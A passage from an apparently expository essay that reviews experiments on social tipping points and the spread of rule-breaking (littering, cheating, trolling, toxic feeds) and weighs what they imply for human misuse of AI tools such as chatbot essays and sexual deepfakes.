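Experimenters have produced sudden shifts of this kind. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and each member typed a name for it. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own choice and their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name.

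The researchers then added confederates who insisted on a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of 6% of the real participants were using the new name by the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, that share reached between 72% and 100%. In one pair of groups, the new name caught on in one but not in the other, which had one fewer confederate.

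The figure of 25% has become a popular rule of thumb, but Centola and colleagues warn that it is not universal. In their model, the minority has to be larger when people take more past encounters into account. The confederates also never gave up, whatever the consequences. A student who tries a chatbot essay once is not like them, though a core of users who post altered photos every day might be.

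*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) describes experiments without confederates, so any change had to come from the participants. The researchers divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each period, students were paired at random and each chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Then, one by one, participants began to earn more from green. If the two members of a pair chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and whoever had picked the less popular colour paid more. The first people to switch therefore usually lost money.

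The experimenters set the tipping threshold, the share of green choices at which switching pays even for someone who expects to influence nobody, with the formula

tipping threshold = $0.5 - 0.5\,b/p$

where $b$ is the gain from the preferred colour and $p$ is the largest penalty for a mismatch. A bigger gain or a smaller penalty lowers the threshold. At 43%, none of six groups switched to green. At 30% all six did, and at 23% five of six did. When participants chose the penalty themselves, they set it so high that five of six groups stayed with blue, although green would by then have paid everyone more. Across these four conditions, a threshold model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of 24 groups.

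Another condition kept the threshold at 43% but told participants immediately what the others were choosing. Only one of six groups switched, and participants made fewer attempts to start a change than in the ordinary 43% condition, which suggests that visibility doesn't always help new behaviour spread. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that quick feedback discouraged would-be leaders by showing them that most people still chose blue.

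This result fits the visibility formula. The feedback showed blue and green choices equally, which amounts to a weight of 1, whereas people who would never make an altered photo don't show up in a feed full of them. The result also suggests that showing people how rarely others misuse a tool might help keep misuse rare, though the experiment didn't involve misuse. Polling participants on which colour they preferred had a much larger effect than fast feedback, and five of six groups switched after the poll.

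### Why misuse is not a naming game

In both experiments, people earned money by matching their partners. In *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the colour experiment, Efferson (2021) describes the purest real case of such a coordination game. Before dawn on 3 September 1967, drivers in Sweden stopped, switched from the left side of the road to the right, and drove on. They cared only about choosing the same side as everyone else, and no reasonable driver would have stayed on the left on principle.

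In the naming game, players earn money by matching each other, so a lone dissenter loses money in every round. Most people, by contrast, lose nothing by refusing to make a sexual deepfake. Honest students can lose out to cheats, but the advantage of cheating doesn't come from matching classmates, since it is biggest for a lone cheat in an honest class.

In the worked example, everyone would misuse the tool if enough others did. Suppose instead that 80% of people would never misuse it, and that the thresholds of the remaining 20% have the same mean and standard deviation as before.

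| Visibility weight | Misuse settles at, if anyone might join | Misuse settles at, if 80% never would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| 3 | nearly 100% | 0.14% |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 20% |

Because so many users would refuse to join in, a cascade starts only if misuse is nearly 12 times as noticeable as ordinary use, and the cascade ends once the fifth of users who are willing have joined. On a platform with 50 million users, that would still mean 10 million people making sexual deepfakes, which would be a disaster for the victims.

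Efferson warns that a population may have no tipping point if it splits into two camps, each attached to its own behaviour. The split can even deepen if one camp values its behaviour because the other rejects it. For example, illustrators who despise AI images might refuse more firmly to use them as the images spread. Granovetter likewise considered his model of little interest where most thresholds are 0% or 100%, because people's behaviour then hardly depends on what others do.

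People who join may also leave. Granovetter describes cautious people who might enter a riot when half the crowd is in it and leave when it grows so large that they fear reprisals. Users of an AI tool might similarly start misusing it when misuse looks common and stop when it becomes a national scandal. Misuse could then rise and fall even if users' preferences stay the same.

### Why nobody can read the thresholds in advance

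If researchers knew everyone's threshold, they could predict whether ten altered photos would lead to ten more or ten million. But Granovetter concedes that a threshold, as a disposition to act, is hard to measure before the person acts. Thresholds are also specific to a situation. A student's threshold for using AI may differ between a weekly quiz and a final exam, and it may change after the university expels someone.

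One workaround is to infer thresholds from the order in which people joined. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to work out how thresholds related to the women's characteristics, then predicted what happened in the other five. His predictions were better than those of standard methods when these characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse otherwise. Even the successful predictions relied on some information that nobody could have collected beforehand.

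A person's threshold for misuse, meaning how many others would have to do it first, is harder to measure. The thirtieth person to request an altered photo may have seen all 29 earlier requests, two of them, or none, so the order of requests is a poor guide to people's thresholds. Asking people for their thresholds measures only what they say they would do.

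## Offline experiments on seeing others break rules

Researchers can't observe a person's threshold in advance, but they can stage a violation and count how many onlookers then break a rule themselves. They have done this with litter, graffiti, petty theft and small cash prizes. Some experiments recruited participants online, but only for abstract tasks, and none involved misuse of AI.

### Litter in a car park and a watermelon rind

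Cialdini and colleagues tested their theory of norms on 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital car park. The researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with rubbish. On the way to their cars, some people saw an accomplice drop a handbill, while others saw an accomplice just walk by. Each person then found a handbill under the windscreen wiper, with no bin nearby. In the littered car park, seeing the accomplice litter raised the share of people who littered from 32% to 54%. In the clean one, it lowered the share from 14% to 6%.

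Cialdini and colleagues argued that the falling handbill drew people's eyes to the floor, and that a clean floor showed them that hardly anyone littered. Imitation alone would have increased littering in both places. The change in littering was not statistically significant in either place, but the difference between the two changes was.

The researchers then gave handbills to 358 visitors to an amusement park, who walked along a path where between 0 and 16 handbills already lay on the ground. On a clean path 18% littered, compared with 10% when there was one handbill and about 40% on the most heavily littered path. The dip at one handbill could again have been chance. In a third experiment, the researchers left a more noticeable piece of litter, a hollowed-out watermelon rind, by the mailboxes in a women's dormitory, where 484 residents found a flier in their post. Of the women who saw a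 clean floor, 10.7% littered (16 of 149), compared with 3.6% of those who saw only the rind (7 of 193) and 26.7% of those who saw rubbish everywhere. This time the dip was significant, though it depends on a small number of women who littered.

Bergquist, Blumenschein and colleagues (2021) found no earlier attempt to replicate the finding that a single piece of litter reduces littering, so they ran a replication themselves. People again littered less in clean places, but the single piece had the opposite effect. According to FORRT's teaching text *Social Norms*, they observed that even one piece can lead people to litter. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021) replied in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing* that this result fits poorly with much other research on norms and with the replication team's own study of the psychology involved.

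One altered photo in an otherwise ordinary feed resembles the rind. It might remind viewers how unusual such photos are, or it might be the first step towards a feed full of them. A platform would be unwise to rely on the first possibility, because each side has only one significant or nearly significant result. Even Cialdini and colleagues advised against planting a piece of litter to keep a place clean, since littering starts to rise once there are two pieces.

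A fourth experiment added a sign of disapproval, much like angry replies beneath an altered photo. The researchers littered the car park heavily, but for some of the 127 visitors they swept the litter into piles to suggest that somebody disapproved. When the accomplice dropped a handbill near the piles, littering fell from 29% to 18%. When the litter was scattered, the same act raised littering from 33% to 45%. Again, the difference between the two changes was significant, but neither change was significant on its own. Cialdini and colleagues acknowledged that visitors may instead have disliked a person who littered beside neat piles and not wanted to be like them.

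### From graffiti to theft

Seeing one rule broken might also encourage people to break a different one. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg tested this in six field experiments (*The Spreading of Disorder*, 2008). In most of them, they changed a public place in the Dutch city of Groningen and secretly watched how people behaved.

| What people saw or heard | Rule they could break | Number observed | Broke it in the orderly setting | Broke it in the disorderly setting |
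|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti near a sign forbidding it | Dropping a flyer | 154 | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a police notice | Using a forbidden gap in the fence | 93 | 27% | 82% |
| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Dropping a flyer | 120 | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal fireworks | Dropping a flyer | 96 | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope containing €5 | 131 | 13% | 27% |
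| Litter around a mailbox | Stealing an envelope containing €5 | 143 | 13% | 25% |

Keizer and colleagues argued that people who see others behave badly care less about behaving properly, so convenience or profit matters more to them. They thought it unlikely that litter made theft look safe, because the local police tolerated littering but not stealing. That argument is less convincing for graffiti, since a mailbox covered in it might suggest that nobody watches the area.

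The evidence on theft is also the weakest statistically. For the littered mailbox, Keizer and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.047, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05, but the p-value calculated from their test statistic is about 0.06. Both theft experiments used the same comparison group of 71 people, nine of whom stole the envelope. If one more person in that group had stolen it, the graffiti result would have missed the cut-off too. The littering and trespassing results are much stronger, though the hidden observers could usually see which condition they were recording.

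Volker (2017) repeated and extended these experiments on a much larger scale, with 84 field experiments on 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. Disorder had a smaller effect than Keizer and colleagues had suggested.

### Tax-dodging celebrities and missing pens

In *Norm Violations and Behavioral Spillovers*, a working paper from Linnaeus University in Sweden, Goerg, Himmler and König (2024) studied whether and how far seeing one rule broken encourages people to break others. They began in a laboratory, where participants saw how an earlier player had reported a die number and knew that higher reports earned more money. Each participant then did one of three tasks, with just over 90 people per task.

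Participants who had seen someone cheat at a dice task broke the rules of that task more often than those who had seen an honest player, by 20.6 percentage points. In a task where they had to say which side of a screen had more dots, and the wrong answer sometimes paid better, the gap was 19.7 points. In a task where they were supposed to wait at red lights, the gap was 6 points, which could have been chance. Other people had rated the norm in the traffic-light task as the least similar to the norm against cheating at dice.

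Seeing someone cheat did affect behavior at the traffic lights when 95 new participants first played the dice game themselves. Those who had seen a cheat were more likely to cheat at dice (67% compared with 40%) and then crossed more of the red lights (79% compared with 61%). When the computer forced another 67 people to report the die honestly, seeing a cheat made no difference at the lights. Goerg and colleagues concluded that people who copy one violation may go on to commit others. But the groups were small, so chance could explain why the effect appeared in only one version.

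For their field experiment, they advertised a job entering book details into a university library's database. The 99 people who took it did not know they were in an experiment. For the first 25 minutes, some took notes from news articles or biographies about celebrities, such as the tennis player Boris Becker, who had evaded taxes or were accused of it. The others worked on books or on biographies with the tax details removed. Each person then catalogued books for two and a half hours, alone in a room with 20 pens they didn't need.

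Of the workers given news articles about tax evasion, 8 of 25 stole at least one pen, compared with 1 of 25 who had only catalogued books. Of those given biographies, 6 of 24 stole pens when the biographies included the tax details, compared with none of 25 when they didn't. The workers who read about tax evasion catalogued as many books as the others. This fits the laboratory results, because survey participants had rated tax evasion as more similar to theft than to slacking at work.

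The experiment gives strong evidence about actual behavior, but it depends on just 15 people who stole pens. Reading about rich tax evaders may also cause resentment, which could lead people to steal without changing their view of what is normal. Elon Musk also set an example as a famous person when he posted during the Grok trend, but the experiment can't show that fame matters because no participants read about tax evasion by ordinary people.

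### The cheat in the Pittsburgh T-shirt

Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and Differentiation in Unethical Behavior*, reported that the effect of seeing someone cheat depends on who the cheater is. They gave 141 students at Carnegie Mellon University five minutes to solve up to 20 number puzzles, with 50 cents for each one solved. In most conditions, students shredded their worksheets and paid themselves from an envelope of cash, so they could easily cheat. In two of these conditions, an actor stood up after about a minute, announced that he had solved everything, and left with the full $10. He wore either a plain T-shirt, to pass for a fellow student, or a University of Pittsburgh T-shirt.

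When the cheater seemed to be a fellow student, participants claimed to have solved more puzzles than students who saw no cheating. When he wore a Pittsburgh shirt, which marked him as an outsider, they claimed fewer. Nine of the 37 students who saw the apparent insider copied him by claiming all 20 puzzles, compared with one of the 28 who saw the outsider. If this result is right, people may react against misuse by outsiders.

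But Gino and colleagues assigned the conditions to 12 sessions, not to individual students, so each condition had only a few. A student who influenced the mood of a room would affect everyone in it. In a second experiment, with 92 students in six sessions, the actor only asked aloud whether it was OK to cheat, and students then cheated less. Gino and colleagues thought the question made students pay attention to their own standards. They cited an earlier finding that people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior*, a later project with 19 laboratories and 4,674 participants could not reproduce that result.

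Ayal and Ariely both say that they never had the raw data for this paper and that no data are available for reproducing its results. Their statements appear in Many Co-Authors' *Paper #135*, part of a project that records who collected and held the data for Gino's papers. Ayal says that Gino was involved in collecting the data, while Ariely says he doesn't know. Harvard has since revoked Gino's tenure after accusations of data fraud, as Lee, Mao and Paulus reported in *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a 2012 paper on dishonesty by Gino and Ariely was retracted over concerns that data had been fabricated.

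If nobody can check the 2009 data, the result deserves little weight, though none of this proves the data are wrong. Ayal points to later studies with similar patterns, but one of them is about whether people cheat when members of their own group can see them, not whether they cheat after seeing those members do it.

### Does it matter who breaks the rule?

A much larger experiment found no clear difference between insiders and outsiders. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,033 Americans online and asked them to steer a circle through a Y-shaped path. One branch paid $1.00 and the other $0.50, and the stated rule was to take the $0.50 branch. Breaking the rule harmed nobody and carried no penalty. Before choosing, participants watched the recorded moves of seven earlier players, in which either all seven followed the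 rule or one broke it.

Compliance was 60.2% among participants who saw no violation and 54.5% among those who saw one. The researchers had grouped participants by whether they saw a well-known photo of a dress as blue and black or as white and gold. One violation reduced compliance by 8 percentage points when all seven players belonged to the participant's own group, and by 5.6 points when all seven belonged to the other group. The difference between these effects was not significant, but the range of plausible values is wide even with this many participants. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that a violation by an insider could reduce compliance by up to 10 points more than one by an outsider, or by up to 5 points less.

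In a pilot study, people grouped only by the colour of a dress favoured their own group when dividing money, about as much as they favoured their own political party. Participants were anonymous, yet seeing an outsider break the rule affected them about as much as seeing an insider do so. This result fits poorly with SIDE, the theory that anonymous people follow their own group's norms especially closely.

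Learning what real political opponents had chosen did not push people towards the opposite choice either. Pryor, Perfors and Howe (2019), in *Conformity to the descriptive norms of people*, asked Americans what they would do if they saw a man rob a bank and give the money to a run-down orphanage. Participants learned that about 60% of people on their own side of a political divide had made one choice, such as calling the police. Half of them also learned that about 85% of their opponents had made the other choice. That half leaned more towards their opponents' choice than the other half did, whereas a desire to be unlike their opponents should have moved them closer to their own side. The difference was statistically significant in the second experiment, which divided 508 people by political party, but not in the first, which divided 264 people by their views on issues such as gun control.

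Pryor and colleagues don't conclude that identity is irrelevant. In their earlier experiments, people conformed more to their own side when both norms were equally strong. Their dilemma was hypothetical, and decent people could choose either option. Bicchieri and colleagues likewise note that their rule had no moral content and was not part of either group's identity. An illustrator who despises a deepfake forum may therefore still recoil from what its members do. But in these experiments, the main evidence that people recoil from an outsider's cheating comes from the 2009 study, whose data nobody can check.

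### Are bad examples stronger than good ones?

Most of these experiments can't show whether seeing a violation makes people more likely to break rules, because they compare people who saw a violation with people who saw someone behave well. Any difference between the two groups could come from the bad example, the good one, or both. Molleman and colleagues also tested people who saw nobody, with about 200 participants in each condition. In their traffic-light task, 58% of those who saw nobody waited for green. The figure was 47% among those who saw a player jump the light immediately, and 39% among those who saw a player wait a while before jumping it. Seeing a player wait for green raised the figure only slightly, to 64%.

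One possible reason is that people already expect others to follow rules, so they learn little from seeing someone do so. Good examples may also work better when friends set them. Bicchieri and colleagues describe their earlier experiment on giving or taking money, in which good and bad examples had similar effects when they came from people close to the participant. Among examples from socially distant people, only bad ones had an effect. This might affect how well norm messages reduce misuse.

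Making the rule vague reduced compliance about as much as showing participants a bad example. When Molleman and colleagues added a yellow light before the green one, only 39% of participants who saw no other player waited for green. Seeing another player move on yellow did not reduce compliance further, perhaps because participants willing to bend the rule already had an excuse. Similarly, if a university's chatbot policy is unclear, a classmate's bad example may make little difference, and clarifying the policy could reduce misuse more than hiding the example would. Compliance was lowest when the rule was vague and participants had seen someone jump the red light, but 31% still waited for green.

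People who see a violation may come to think it is acceptable, or they may think it is just as wrong but care less. Deutchman and colleagues provide evidence for the first possibility. Their participants judged a behaviour more favourably after hearing that 80% of people did it, though they changed their beliefs about what other people consider moral more than their own moral views. A student who learns that most of the class submits chatbot essays might conclude that classmates don't mind, while still minding somewhat. Goerg and colleagues favour the second possibility. They estimated that seeing someone cheat at dice cut the weight people gave to the norm, relative to money, by 46%, though the estimate fell just short of statistical significance. Their calculation assumed that people's view of the norm stayed the same, so it couldn't have detected the change that Deutchman and colleagues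 found.

### How large the effects are

The effects range from about 6 percentage points in Bicchieri and colleagues' experiment to 55 in Keizer and colleagues' fence experiment. The smaller experiments mostly report larger effects, as one would expect if researchers tend to publish significant results, because an effect in a small sample has to look large to be significant. Volker combined 84 field experiments in an analysis similar to a meta-analysis and also found a smaller effect than the original team.

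Sample size is only part of the explanation. Participants in the Y-shaped task saw six people follow the rule for every one who broke it, while those in Goerg and colleagues' laboratory saw only one person, who cheated. In Molleman and colleagues' experiment, the gap between people who saw a player jump the light immediately and those who saw one wait for green was 17 points, close to the 20 that Goerg and colleagues found for dice.

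Randomly varying what people see also lets researchers estimate how many have low thresholds for breaking a rule, though not which people do. In the Y-shaped task, about 40% of people broke the rule after seeing everyone else follow it, so their threshold was effectively zero. Another 6% or so broke it once one player in seven had done so. The remaining 54% either needed to see more violations or would never have broken the rule. These estimates assume that seeing the violation deterred nobody from breaking the rule.

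### What carries over to AI misuse

Undisclosed AI coursework is much like these tasks in that a student breaks a rule for personal gain, has a fair chance of escaping punishment, and harms no obvious victim. It would be surprising if seeing classmates do it had no effect. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because the experimenters deliberately removed several reasons why bad examples might matter. Goerg and colleagues tested whether participants understood how to cheat and what they would gain, and there was no punishment, so participants had little to learn about whether cheating was possible or safe. A student may learn both from a friend's chatbot essay, so real examples could have a larger effect than laboratory ones.

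The experiments provide much less evidence about sexual deepfakes. Many people leave a flyer on the ground when nobody is watching, and 40% of participants broke the rule in the Y-shaped task without any encouragement. Few people are as ready to make a sexual image of a classmate. A 6-point effect among people who are often tempted can't be assumed to hold for a behaviour that most people would never consider. Deutchman and colleagues' participants also changed their views less when the behaviour was harmful. The victims in these experiments suffer at most a minor loss, such as a €5 note or some library pens.

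The spillover results suggest that seeing one kind of AI misuse could encourage similar kinds. A student who sees classmates submit chatbot essays might be more willing to invent a source or have a chatbot take an online quiz, but there is little reason to expect the student to start making deepfakes. None of the experiments tested this prediction. They also measured behaviour within minutes or hours of a violation, usually after a single exposure. Someone who sees altered photos every day for a month could become steadily more willing to make them, or stop noticing them.

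## Online experiments on exposure to bad behaviour

Researchers can change what people see on social media for weeks at a time and then read what those people write. They have used this method to study trolling, hate speech and political hostility, but not the misuse of AI tools. In three experiments, people who saw less bad behaviour behaved better. In a fourth, which changed the feeds of 2,000 people, seeing less of it made no detectable difference to what they posted.

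### Three nasty comments and a hard quiz

Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, tested whether ordinary people will troll if circumstances push them towards it. They paid 667 Americans to take a quiz and then discuss an article urging women to vote for Hillary Clinton. Some got an easy quiz. The rest got one so hard that they averaged 1.9 correct answers out of 15, and were then told the supposed average score, which was eight. A questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz put people in a worse mood.

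Some participants in each group then saw three troll comments under the article, including one that called Clinton a "soon-to-be felon", while the others saw three milder comments. Everyone had to write at least one comment. Two raters, who didn't know what each participant had seen, counted a comment as trolling if it was offensive, irrelevant or likely to provoke anger. The table gives the share of comments they classed as trolling.

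| | Mild comments first | Troll comments first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

The paper's text swaps the 47% and 49% figures, but its statistical model matches its table. In that model, troll comments raised the odds of trolling by 68% and the hard quiz by 89%, so the bad mood caused by the quiz had at least as large an effect as seeing others troll.

Requiring participants to comment makes the experiment less realistic, because many people who read an unpleasant thread would normally write nothing. The definition of trolling also included sarcasm and off-topic remarks, which helps explain why a third of the comments counted as trolling even under the best conditions.

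Cheng and colleagues also examined 16.5 million comments on CNN.com, where users could flag abuse. They looked at people with no previous flagged comments. If someone else in a person's thread had written a flagged comment, that person's next comment in a different discussion had a 2.2% chance of being flagged, compared with 1.7% for people from a thread with no flagged comments under the same article. For people who had written a flagged comment themselves, the figure was 4.6%, compared with 2.1% for similar users who hadn't. Exposure to trolling alone was a weak predictor of later trolling, and the 0.5-percentage-point difference may not reflect influence, since people choose which threads to join.

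### Deleting hostile comments or answering them

*Normative change and culture of hate* (Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter, 2018) compared removing hostile comments with objecting to them. The researchers built a German-language forum where 180 people commented on pictures about feminism, LGBT rights, refugees and poverty. One group saw two friendly, two neutral and two hostile comments. For a second group, the researchers removed the hostile comments without mentioning it. A third group saw only three friendly comments. The fourth saw hostile comments and replies objecting to them, such as one calling a comment "a prejudiced judgment".

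In Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's experiment, participants were significantly less likely to write hate speech when the researchers had removed the hostile comments but left the neutral ones. The researchers concluded that people were probably influenced by what others did (the descriptive norm) rather than by what others condemned (the injunctive norm).

That conclusion needs some caution. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the objections. The objections also appeared alongside hostile comments, so participants saw both that people break the norm and that others disapprove, and these two influences may have cancelled out. In the littered car park, by contrast, a sign of disapproval seemed to turn a bad example into a deterrent.

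The forum with only friendly comments did not produce the least hostility, which is harder to explain because it contained no bad examples. Perhaps the unanimous praise looked fake or made people want to contradict it.

### Six weeks with toxic posts hidden

The most realistic evidence that bad behaviour spreads comes from experiments on people's own social media feeds. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For two weeks the extension only recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube. The researchers then used it to hide toxic text from 391 randomly chosen participants for six weeks, without telling them.

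An algorithm gave each post and comment a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 means about three in ten human raters would call the text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that it might drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid everything above 0.3, usually in less than half a second, and closed the gap on the page. This removed 6.6% of the content the platforms served these users and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. The platforms' algorithms did not adjust and kept serving both groups equally toxic material. The extension worked only on computers, but participants did roughly 40% of their Twitter and Facebook browsing on other devices.

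Users could still write whatever they liked. The table shows how the toxicity of their own posts and comments changed, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

| Platform | Average toxicity score | Estimated change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.037 | −0.011 (−30%) | −61% to about 0% |
| Twitter | 0.075 | −0.019 (−25%) | −41% to −10% |
| YouTube | 0.081 | −0.037 (−46%) | From a complete drop to a 39% rise |

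The Twitter result is fairly solid, while the Facebook result only just reaches statistical significance. The YouTube estimate is the largest of the three, but it is not statistically significant and is very imprecise because few participants wrote anything there. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that watching videos interrupts the link between reading toxic comments and writing them, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that YouTube is different.

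The effect was stronger among people whose feeds were more toxic than average at the start. This matters for AI misuse because the people who see the most of it may be those who follow the accounts that produce it.

It is less clear why users became politer. They may have learned from their cleaner feeds that toxic comments were unusual or unwelcome. But in a survey at the end of the experiment, they rated seven toxic posts about as toxic as the control group did, which gives no sign that their standards had changed. Only 384 people took the survey, so it could have missed a change.

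A simpler explanation is that people often post insults in reply to other insults, and they can't reply to comments they haven't seen. In that case, the extension removed provocations without changing anyone's idea of what is normal. People with cleaner feeds may also have skipped posting on days when they would have been angry. The researchers could measure a person's toxicity only on days when that person posted, so skipping those days would lower the average even if people were just as rude when they did post.

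### Why people look at what they dislike

Hiding toxic posts also made people use the platforms less. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and the number of ads people saw there fell by 27%. Time on Twitter didn't change significantly, but people opened it less often. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a small effect. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing.

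In a separate experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked 4,120 people to copy out social media posts and let them click to see the comments. About a third did so. A toxic post raised that share by 6 percentage points compared with a milder version. The increase was larger for a racist post than for one with a swear word, although participants found the racist post less entertaining than the harmless sentence it replaced. So a high view count on an altered photo doesn't mean that the people who viewed it approve of it.

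In a follow-up, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues used a similar extension with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. They report that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression. Their main findings concern mental health rather than the toxicity of users' own posts, so they neither confirm nor undermine the earlier result on contagion. But participants with filtered feeds also came to see themselves less favourably, perhaps because they had fewer badly behaved people to compare themselves with. If so, some people use others' bad behaviour to feel better about themselves rather than as an example to follow.

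### A feed that changed perceptions but not posts

William Brady and colleagues ran an experiment on Bluesky, a social platform that lets outsiders design feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds. The first favoured posts likely to attract engagement, as the feeds on major platforms do. The second showed the newest posts first, and the third made extreme users less prominent. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards, but its users did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared.

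Exposure to toxic posts changed participants' view of what other people accept. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that people who saw more toxic posts thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it really was. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often attract pushback, so a feed full of arguments makes the community look disapproving. In Northwestern University's account, Brady seems to describe the opposite error, that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. But that account also calls the direction unexpected, which fits the Kellogg version better, because Brady had earlier theorised that such feeds make extreme views look more accepted.

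If the Kellogg version is right, these users had a reason to be more hostile, because other people were, but also a reason to hold back, because other people seemed to mind. The two may have balanced out. Someone who saw both the requests to undress the musician from Rio and her protest would have seen a similar mix of bad behaviour and objection to it.

Kellogg Insight notes that hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic content under any of the feeds, so there may also have been little behaviour to change. Bluesky's users lean left, and eight weeks may be too short for a change in perceptions to affect behaviour.

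People's stated intentions have been easier to shift than their behaviour. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies in which 7,295 people used a simulated social platform. Feeds that favoured engagement overrepresented moral and emotional political posts, so people overestimated how common such posts were, and this was linked to a stronger intention to write them. On Bluesky, people with a similar kind of feed did not post differently. The two projects differ in other ways, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with studies of AI misuse, many of which can measure only what people say they would be willing to do.

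### Bad comments that provoke good ones

Seeing people behave badly can also prompt others to speak up. Donati and Song (*The Influence of the Vocal Few*, 2026) paid Facebook to show posts for a racial justice organisation to about a million Americans. Each post had two supportive comments, two opposing comments, one of each, or none. Opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 43%, from about 20 to 29 per 100,000 people. Around nine-tenths of the additional responses supported the post. Supportive comments had no clear effect.

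Opponents of the post mostly prompted its supporters to comment. The experiment varied whether the comments agreed with the post, not how rude they were, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that toxicity spreads. But it shows that a busier thread may contain more resistance rather than more imitation.

Silent readers may react differently from people who reply. In a separate survey experiment with 3,868 people, Donati and Song found that opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2%. A thread where many people defend a deepfake victim might similarly make some readers more sympathetic to the people who made the deepfake. These experiments didn't test that situation, but the possibility means researchers can't judge the effect of visible misuse from the replies alone.

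### Eye contact and anonymity

These experiments changed what people saw others do. Researchers have also tested whether being online makes people behave worse even without a bad example, as Suler's theory of disinhibition implies. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak (2012) separately varied the three conditions named in the title of their paper, *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition*. According to Scientific American, pairs of people chatted by computer from different rooms. Some shared identifying personal details, some could see each other's bodies from the side by webcam, and some had to keep almost constant eye contact through a close-up camera.

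Lack of eye contact contributed most to hostility. Participants were twice as likely to be hostile when they couldn't see their partner's eyes, according to Scientific American. When they kept eye contact, they rarely made threats, even if they were anonymous and only their eyes were on screen. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak argue that earlier researchers may have blamed anonymity for effects partly caused by the lack of eye contact.

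A photo doesn't provide the same restraint, because the classmate whose picture a man alters isn't looking back at him. This could help explain why people do things with an AI tool that they would never do in front of the victim. It doesn't explain why seeing others misuse the tool would make them more willing to do so, because there is no eye contact whether or not they have seen others misuse it.

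### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments changed people's surroundings by very different amounts. Cheng and colleagues' participants saw either three troll comments in a row or none, and then had to write something. The browser extension removed most of the toxic text that people saw on their computers, including comments they might have answered. The Bluesky experiment only changed the mix of posts, and its participants rarely engaged with toxic ones anyway. If they wrote very few toxic posts, even a drop of a quarter would be hard to detect. The Bluesky result is therefore compatible with a modest effect like the one on Twitter, but does not support a large one.

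Mood is another complication, because a hostile feed can worsen people's mood while showing them bad examples, two influences that Cheng and colleagues varied separately. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes experiments that showed some people less political hostility and others more. Seeing less hostility reduced the anger and sadness people reported while using the feed, and seeing more increased them, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions after the experiments ended. Some of the contagion on Twitter and Facebook may therefore reflect a temporary bad mood rather than a changed sense of what is acceptable.

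The same experiments found no measurable change in how many times a day people used the platform. Reducing hostility may therefore lower engagement by less than the browser experiment suggests, at least when the feed moves posts down instead of hiding them.

### A rude reply and a request to a machine

A rude comment is usually a reaction to someone, so mood and provocation matter a lot. On CNN.com, people who had just written a flagged comment became less likely to write another as the minutes passed. Students don't submit chatbot essays out of anger at a classmate's chatbot essay, so a student with an essay due on Friday has no similar reason to become less willing to use a chatbot as time passes.

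Some requests for sexual deepfakes are much closer to insults, such as any that were meant to punish the musician from Rio for complaining. The trolling experiments are most relevant to this kind of pile-on and less relevant to someone who alters a classmate's photo alone and shows it to nobody.

As with the offline experiments, visible misuse of AI could have a larger effect than these results suggest. Seeing others misuse AI may teach people how to do it and make them worry about falling behind if they don't, whereas people already know how to be rude and don't fall behind by staying polite.

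The effect could also be smaller for sexual deepfakes than for rudeness, since many people are occasionally rude, just as many occasionally litter. On CNN.com, people with no previous flagged comments wrote 26% of the flagged comments.

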